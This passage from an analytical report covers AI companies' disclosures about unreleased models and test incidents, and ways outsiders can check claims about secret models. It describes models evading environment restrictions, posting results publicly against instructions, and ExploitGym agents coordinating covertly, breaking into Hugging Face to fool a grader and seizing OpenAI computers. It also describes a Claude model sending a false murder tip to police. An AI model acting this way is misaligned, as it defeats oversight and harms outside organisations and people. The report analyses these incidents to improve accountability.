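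| **Not disclosed** | During limited internal use, the model takes actions that nobody wanted, and OpenAI pauses access |
| **"Several weeks" before 20 July** | OpenAI restores limited access, with new safeguards |
| **20 July 2026** | OpenAI publishes an account of the behaviour, the pause and the safeguards |

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around the limits on its environment. In one task, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was evading a security check.

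In another incident, OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for adjusting how much the small model learns at each step. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on Slack, which the company uses for internal messaging. The contest's instructions told entrants to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so.

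The conflicting instructions partly excuse the model, since a person might also have wondered which to follow. But OpenAI had restricted the model's access to the outside world, and the model got past those restrictions to post, so it did more than misread a request.

OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cited the post. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which another company was testing on the same contest. Claude found the post, used the idea and credited it. OpenAI's model had in effect announced a capability without anyone at the company approving it, and had disclosed a method that OpenAI might have preferred to keep secret.

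The harm seems to have been small in this case because the method only makes a small model cheaper to train. The same sequence of events would be much worse if the result were a way to attack widely used software, since people who had read the post would still know the method after it was closed.

After the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of the model's actions, since each step can seem harmless alone. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some belonging to other employees,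 without a good reason. OpenAI said it had seen no serious evasion since restoring access. It did not give the number of incidents before or after the changes, so readers have to accept its judgement of how much the safeguards helped.

#### What OpenAI knew in May

The most important missing fact is the date of the pause. If OpenAI already knew about the incidents on 20 May, its announcement was a clear case of selective disclosure, because the company reported that the model could pursue a hard problem to the end without help but left out that the same persistence led it to ignore restrictions. If the incidents came later, OpenAI had nothing to leave out in May, and a delay of several weeks to investigate and make repairs would be reasonable. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing two dates, which would not help criminals or competitors.

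Still, OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the July account. The model was not on sale, so no launch required a system card. The account embarrassed OpenAI, but other companies building models for long tasks could learn from the faults it described and from the failure of OpenAI's existing tests to catch them.

### Whether a model is safer inside the company

METR argued in January 2025 that an AI model can be dangerous even if the company publishes only its results and keeps the model to itself. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before the company sells it to anyone. Criminals or a hostile state could steal it. An employee could use it for private or political ends. The model could also pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or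 copying itself to machines outside the company's control. A safety test just before launch does little to reduce these dangers if staff have already been using the model for months.

METR added that training a model is harder to reverse than using it. A company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and those of internal use by telling staff to stop using it. But somebody could still steal the weights unless the company deleted them.

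In July, OpenAI documented a case of the third danger METR identified, though the consequences in that case were mild. Unreleased models were also involved in that month's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The table compares the main dangers of selling access to a model with those of keeping it for staff.

| Danger | If customers can use the model | If only staff can use it |
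|---|---|---|
| **Strangers misuse it** | Likely at some scale, if safeguards fail | Mostly avoided |
| **Thieves steal the weights** | Possible | Possible |
| **Employees misuse it** | Possible | Possible |
| **It takes unwanted actions** | In customers' systems and the company's own | In the company's own systems, and sometimes beyond them |
| **Nobody notices a fault** | Less likely, with many users watching | More likely |

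Keeping a model inside the company removes one large danger and leaves most of the others. There is a strong reason not to release a model if its main risk is that strangers would use it to attack computers, but withholding it helps much less if the main risk is the model's own behaviour.

A model with no customers can also cause many incidents if staff use it heavily. If a model takes a seriously unwanted action in one out of every 10,000 long tasks, and staff give it 2,000 such tasks a day, the company should expect one serious incident every five days. These numbers are invented, but a company that uses its best model to write most of its code and to help build the next model could easily give it that much work. An unnoticed fault in that code or in the next model could do lasting damage.

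Using a model only inside the company is usually safer than releasing it immediately, but less safe than stopping all use until its faults are fixed, as OpenAI did for a time, or waiting to train the model until the company can control it. METR recommended that companies forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, test it before staff use it widely, and give employees who report problems much stronger protection.

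A company that decides never to release a model could become less careful, since it would no longer have to build safeguards for customers or prepare for the scrutiny that comes with a launch. Relying on customers to find faults is not ideal, but a company that keeps its model internal needs another way to find them, such as regular outside testing.

#### What staff told Axios

People inside the companies were debating the same question by late 2026. On 24 November the news site Axios published Mills's report, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. The sources said unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the public ones, and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the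 companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

One proposal was to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes a compromise in which companies would keep such models internal but sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers could give a product a task and get the result, but could not direct the model freely. According to Huxiu, one insider saw OpenAI's October manuscripts as a kind of rehearsal for this, since the company had published the results but did not release the model. Many of the sources disagreed with the plan because they thought testing and using such a model inside the company was also very dangerous.

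Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. It also said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied, in the replies Mills reports, that staff had these fears. Anthropic also agreed with METR on the main point, which makes it harder for the company to present internal use as a safe alternative later.

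The report is hard to weigh because its sources are anonymous. Two dozen is a large number for a news story but a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves and how many were repeating colleagues. People who are frightened, or who have lost an argument at work, may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who are satisfied. But these sources risked their jobs by talking, and OpenAI's July account independently confirms that at least one internal model had evaded its restrictions. The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but much weaker evidence that the models are impossible to control, because it doesn't describe any test in enough detail for anyone to judge.

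Such a report, like Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, can also serve as publicity, even when the people behind it mean to raise an alarm.

### How well a proof warns the public

Publishing results from internal models benefits the public by revealing abilities people would otherwise have no way of seeing. METR gave the example of image generators. People who know that a model can make a convincing fake photograph can be suspicious of photographs, and so may avoid being fooled by whoever has the model. Similarly, mathematicians who saw the May proof could start thinking about how to teach, publish and award credit in a field where AI solves open problems. They would have had less time if OpenAI had said nothing until the model was on sale.

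A proof is also harder to fake than most capability announcements. Anyone with the right software can check a Lean proof, and outside experts have reviewed other results, such as OpenAI's on the Yang–Mills equations of physics and Anthropic's on cryptography.

Mathematics is probably the least alarming thing that internal models do well. OpenAI argued in May that a model able to keep a long argument coherent would be useful in biology, physics and engineering. The same ability might be useful for breaking into computers, but a company has good reasons not to publish an attack as proof of that. People who learn about internal models mainly from theorems will therefore see their harmless abilities first and may underestimate the rest.

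A model's proofs are an even poorer guide to its behaviour. Readers of the May paper could not have guessed that the model would post its work publicly against instructions. The October announcement was a clear improvement because it gave the number of problems attempted and the computing used, but it did not say whether the new model had behaved similarly during internal use. OpenAI had described such incidents once before, so it knew how to do so without teaching anyone to repeat them.

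## What companies disclose when test containment fails

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described how a model had evaded restrictions during internal use. The next day, it reported that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which had announced the intrusion on 16 July. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute soon reported failures in their own tests.

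### Why realistic tests are hard to contain

A test of whether a model can attack computers is most useful when the conditions resemble a real attack. Real attackers can use the internet, and the AI Security Institute used to allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests. When it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, it asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the simulation and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute no longer allows internet access by default.

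Testers also switch off safeguards, since a refusal hides what the model can do. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents (copies of a model that use tools to work through a task on their own) attack pieces of software. It turned off the systems that normally block dangerous requests and let some agents reason for far longer than customers can let them. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into outside systems more than 100-fold. A test under those conditions would have been much safer, but OpenAI would have learned less about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

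More runs also make an escape more likely. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape, independent of the others. The chance of at least one escape is then about 1% over 100 runs and about 86% over 20,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and their chances were not independent, because an agent that found a way out could share it with the others.

A test can only measure further progress if it includes tasks that the best models fail, but testers can't always tell a very hard task from an impossible one. OpenAI found in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent that has several days to work on an impossible task has plenty of time to look for ways to cheat.

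The need for realism doesn't explain why OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, since a company can watch an agent's written reasoning without lowering its score. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

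### The break-in

In May, during training, some agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared service that supplied software to their separate machines. By the end of the month they had also used it to reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team had noticed both problems. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

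The next day, agents set up a new message board, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of the company's production systems and took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

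The agents did not need to do any of this to pass the test, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that an automated grader would check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused.

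Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of its computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data. It did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

### Whether commercial pressure contributed

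No public evidence shows that pressure for better scores or faster results caused the break-in. OpenAI blames the impossible tasks, the models' persistence, the messages between agents, missing safeguards and its own failure to pass on early warnings. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so OpenAI did not need its score for a launch. METR did not investigate whether that model might have helped train later products.

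Haste or a misjudgement of the danger could explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and why OpenAI resumed testing two days after opening a security investigation on 5 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the controls it imposed after the break-in came "at the cost of research velocity", and it also paused some training. The prospect of slowing research gives any AI company a motive to put off such controls, though this doesn't show that OpenAI did so for that reason.

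The AI Security Institute had a similar failure although it has no models to sell, so wanting a realistic test can evidently be enough to make testers take too much risk. Commercial pressure could still make a company take more risk. Determining whether it did so at OpenAI would require records of who decided to continue the tests and why.

### How the public found out

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
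|---|---|---|
| **16 July** | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| **21 July** | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's, and it had been testing them with reduced safeguards |
| **28 July** | OpenAI | One of the models was an internal prototype, and agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| **29 July** | Hugging Face | A detailed technical account of the attack |
| **5 August** | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had used a message board, and the events leading to the attack began in May |
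| **26 August** | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood | What staff had noticed beforehand, and how the agents organised the attack |

OpenAI made its first statement two days after the 19 July alert, which is quick for such a complicated breach. The statement was also partly a capability announcement, describing the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraging security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Defenders needed to know what such models could do, but the invitation also used the accident to promote a product.

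OpenAI released details more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions at a media event. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's long account with the brief update from the company responsible.

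Some of the delay was reasonable, because early findings can be wrong. OpenAI first said, in a statement it labelled preliminary, that the agents had broken in to get the test solutions. METR later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers.

The late disclosure of the warnings is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report them only after OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. A company protecting its reputation might disclose the most embarrassing facts last, but an honest investigation might also reach them last if it started with the break-in and worked backwards. OpenAI could help readers decide by saying when its leaders first learned of the May and June warnings.

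Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, and that OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. The prompt matters because an instruction to succeed at any cost would make the agents' behaviour less surprising. METR partly filled this gap, reporting that the agents were instructed to attack the software through one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

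Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's. It contained no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, although the company quoted several messages in a blog post published the same day.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on an investigation on 29 July. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, making six days in all.

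OpenAI limited the researchers to studying the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the first messages in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement listed seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

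Around the time of the agreement, METR published what it thinks outside investigators need after a serious incident. The table compares what OpenAI provided with METR's main requirements, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR said investigators need | What METR and Redwood got |
|---|---|
| **Permission to run the models involved** | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack |
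| **Complete transcripts** | About 1,300, covering roughly 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July |
| **Interviews with staff** | Conversations with nine researchers |
| **Searches of the training data** | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI had blocked its own researchers' access to the internal model too. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just broken into two companies' systems, but it prevented METR from testing what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

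The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. This was risky because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

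#### What OpenAI could remove

METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation.

A statement at the top of the published report limits OpenAI's power to remove findings. It says that, apart from the redactions mentioned in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The two organisations tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, and the statement would have disclosed any important disagreement. This made it hard for OpenAI to remove a damaging finding without readers noticing, but the statement covers only the conclusions METR was allowed to reach.

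The marked redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, and the size of some agents' reasoning budgets. Competitors might learn something from the budget figures, but the figures would also be useful to anyone planning a safer test, because OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board.

METR admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages the concern affected, but it presumably made METR more inclined to soften its criticism.

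#### Whether it was independent

Online critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could edit the result, and would decide whether METR got access after the next incident. Some compared this unfavourably with transport accident investigations, which the operator doesn't control. One argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn once it learned that the agents had started coordinating before the period that most of the records covered.

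METR replied in the online discussion that root causes were outside the agreed scope. It defends itself more broadly in its report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI for the analysis. OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered its questions while still conducting its own investigation, and supplied much more data after METR pointed out gaps in the first set. METR believes this sets a strong precedent.

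The critics are right about the limits on METR's independence, but withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning. METR also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader. But METR had no comparable opportunity to examine why OpenAI's staff failed to stop the agents.

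### Anthropic's reports

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In one incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the application was not part of the exercise.

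Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed the incidents. Anthropic might have avoided detection by staying silent, so it deserves more credit for these disclosures than a company that admits to an incident after the victim has reported it.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the gap in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident shows that outside investigators can expose gaps in a company's records just by asking for them.

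Anthropic also offered METR better terms than OpenAI had. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. The first agreement was to last eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

#### The false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that normally required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its web-browsing tool. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

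Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It gave few details and did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The Philadelphia police identified themselves that same day as the force that had received a false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had sent the tip to a police website on 18 July, posing as someone who might know about the case. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

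The police system marked the tip as spam, so "minimal" may fairly describe the practical effect. The police took it more seriously, pointing out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that they also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks after the event. If Claude had sent a more convincing tip, detectives could have wasted weeks on it before learning it was false.

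Any model that can fill in forms could have sent the tip in this case if its testers had given it access to live websites. The case did not involve a dangerous capability or an especially powerful model. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That should prevent similar accidents, but it will also make the tests less like ordinary use, because customers do let Claude browse the live web.

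### What companies leave out

In these reports, companies disclosed much that outsiders could not have learned, including how their agents reasoned and how staff missed warnings. They disclosed less about their own decisions. For example, OpenAI reported that on-call staff saw no need to stop the June test, but not why they thought so or whether anyone worried about delaying the results.

A company decides which incidents to look for and which are serious enough to publish. Anthropic's incident count rose from three to four because it searched more transcripts.

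Victims and outside testers can fill in some of these omissions. Hugging Face published first and in more detail than OpenAI, and the Philadelphia police supplied the name and the complaint missing from Anthropic's account. The AI Security Institute reported its incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August, well before Anthropic published its own assessment. But an organisation can't publicise an intrusion it never notices, and a failure that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it.

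A court may be able to obtain some of what OpenAI left out. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state could cite OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June to argue that the company should have seen the danger. OpenAI could reply that its staff recognised their significance only in hindsight.

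The suit could make other companies more guarded about what they publish voluntarily, since a candid report may help someone sue them. It could also give the state access to internal messages from the days when OpenAI let the tests continue, which might show whether pressure to get results was a factor.

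## Checking claims about models that outsiders cannot use

A court can order a company to hand over its records, but few claims about AI models reach a court. Outsiders usually have to check a claim while the company keeps the model secret, and sometimes while the evaluator keeps the test secret too. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Whom readers must trust |
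|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing with secret questions** | How well one version of the model does on questions it has not seen | Whether customers will get that version | The evaluator, and the company if it can see the questions |
| **Publishing a hash, then the content** | That the company had the content by a certain date | What else it had and never revealed | Whoever recorded the date |
| **Publishing a result anyone can check** | That the result is correct | The cost, the failures and the human help | Almost nobody |
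| **Showing the result to experts** | What the result means and how serious it is | Anything the company did not show them | The experts |
| **Letting a reviewer read the company's full argument** | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence the company left out | The reviewer, and the company's records |

### Secret questions and secret models

When an evaluator tests Heron with secret questions, each side takes a risk by being open with the other. A company that sees the questions can train its next model on them. An evaluator who sees how Heron works could pass the methods to a competitor or fail to protect the weights from theft.

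Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. For example, Heron's makers might want to hide its training data, while the evaluator needs to know whether that data included the test questions. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a specialised drawing language, but this would be less impressive if the model had trained on many similar drawings.

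The company may also want to hide which version of the model it supplied. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators could check whether two tests used the same model without learning how it worked. This is easy to do, but the company assigns the identifiers, so evaluators still have to trust it not to give two different models the same one.

Test questions are hard to keep secret from an AI company when the model runs on its servers, because testers have to send the questions there in full. Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Students remember few of the SAT questions they see, whereas an AI company can log every question its model receives.

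#### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that companies could not train models on them. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model the following month, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 could score over 25% with a large amount of computing.

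Fortune (2025) reported a "benchmarking scandal" in January 2025 over OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and answers, except for the answers to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.

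Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, according to a statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI, whose score made the news, had access to problems that were kept secret from the public and its competitors.

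Epoch published its own FrontierMath result for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model. o3 scored about 10%. BusinessGhana carried a report that the 25% OpenAI announced in December was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing than the released one, and that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, also found the released o3 much weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. This suggests that the models differed, since leaked FrontierMath answers would not have raised a score on another test. But for four months the public had compared o3 with its rivals using a score that no customer could reproduce.

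The holdout set gives less protection against cheating than it seems to. Suppose a model can solve 25% of such problems, and its maker has trained it on the answers to the 250 problems outside the holdout. On the 50 holdout problems, luck alone typically moves the score by about 6 points. The holdout score would have to be about 13 points below the score on the other 250 before the gap was statistically convincing, so a company that gained 5 points by cheating would probably escape notice. OpenAI also receives the holdout questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

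Secrecy also made FrontierMath's errors hard for outsiders to find, because they could see only a few sample problems in the 19 months after it was announced. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a notice from May 2026 that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If every one of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

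Independent scores also depend on the test settings. Fortune (2026) found that when OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, the draft it gave journalists listed a score of 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, while the published version listed 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal and pointed to the foundation's independent score of 99.9%. The foundation measured that score with a particularly powerful setup, so the score confirms what Astra can do under those conditions but provides little evidence of what an ordinary customer would get.

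#### Hiding the questions but not the design

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content secret and its design public. The content is the questions, answers and marking rules. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board, which runs the SAT, hides its current questions but publishes studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

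GPT-4's results on problems from a programming contest site illustrate what happens without secrecy. It solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. Economic theory offers another argument for secrecy. In one economic model, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results. A company that dislikes risk then has to improve on everything, since it can't tell which skills will count.

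One worry is that evaluators who sell services to the companies they test might shape a private test to suit those clients. The FrontierMath case suggests that evaluators should also publish who funds a test and who has access to it. Even if Epoch had described the design of its test perfectly, readers would still have been misled about who held the answers.

#### When the company runs the test

If the model is more secret than the test, the company can run the outsiders' test itself and give them the records. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd had built ExploitBench, a test based on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic ran its models on the test and sent the results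 and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them.

Mythos Preview took full control of V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so even once with the standard tools. These successes are hard to fake because the scoring was automatic and repeated each attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model could not pass by reusing a leaked memory address. But the researchers had to trust that the transcripts came from the model Anthropic named and that the company had not run the test more often than the rules allowed.

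### Publishing a hash first

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it used hashes to commit to its descriptions of many unrepaired flaws without revealing them.

Suppose Heron finds a flaw in a bank's software on 1 March. Its makers write a one-page description, add a long string of random characters, run the whole text through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and publish the 64-character result that day. In May, once the bank has repaired the flaw, they publish the page and the random characters. Anyone can then run the same function on the full text and get the same 64 characters. Changing a single comma would have produced a completely different result, so the company must have had that exact text on 1 March.

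The random characters matter when the content is easy to guess. If the company committed to the sentence "Heron passed 9 of 12 tests" without them, an outsider could hash the sentence with each score from 0 to 12 and see which hash matched. Readers also need to be sure of the date, because a company that posts the hash only on its own website could add it later and backdate the page. The company should therefore post the hash somewhere that other people keep copies.

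A matching hash is no evidence that the company chose a fair sample of reports to reveal. Suppose the model Heron has reported 200 flaws, and 40 of those reports are false alarms. The company publishes a hash of each report and later reveals the text of ten, all describing real and serious flaws. All ten hashes match, but readers can't tell from them that 40 of the other reports are false alarms.

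The company could partly fix this problem by letting an outsider choose which hashes to open. If she picked ten at random, she would have a 10% chance of missing all the false alarms, and with twenty, less than 1%. She would have to keep the descriptions confidential if the flaws were still unrepaired. However, her sample would represent only the company's list, and the company might have removed its worst mistakes before publishing any hashes.

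#### Committing to a model

A company can commit to a whole model in a similar way, which would address the worry that it might test one version and sell another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a calculation was carried out correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the calculation's secret numbers, which here are the model's weights.

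The main obstacle is the extra computation that proofs require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so a test that normally takes an hour would take three or four days. An evaluator might reduce the computation by asking for proofs of only a few responses, chosen at random after the company had given them.

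Even an inexpensive way to verify which model was used would leave a good deal unchecked. An evaluator could confirm that she had tested the model the company had committed to, and a customer could confirm that he was using the same one, but neither would know whether the company had trained it on the test questions.

### Results that check themselves

Readers can accept a proof that OpenAI or Anthropic has published in Lean without trusting the company. They do have to trust Lean's own code, and someone has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the famous problem and not an easier one with a similar name. Lean checks the proof, but not how the company got it. For example, OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, and readers have to trust the company about that number.

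Outsiders can check some cryptographic attacks in the same way. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Anthropic estimated that recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, would take about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, or roughly 67 million times less work. It published material for generating and testing fresh keys, so a sceptic can create a key that Anthropic has never seen and test whether the attack recovers it.

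Outsiders can check the attack by running it only on the smallest version of HAWK, where it is practical. For HAWK-512, Anthropic's estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, which is still far too many to carry out, so experts have to check the reasoning instead. Running the attack also can't confirm Anthropic's statement that the model worked for about 60 hours, or show how much people helped.

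Published proofs are a poor measure of how often a model succeeds, because companies choose which problems to try and which results to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom try to correct for this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each AI model gets the same problems, works without human help, has a budget of $300 per problem, and must give its answer in Lean. They tested five models and report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%.

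The test's answers don't have to be kept secret, because nobody knows them yet. The list of questions is public, so readers can count the failures. A company could run an internal model on the same 68 problems and publish all the results. Outsiders could check every success in Lean, but they would still have to rely on the company's account of the budget.

### Panels of experts

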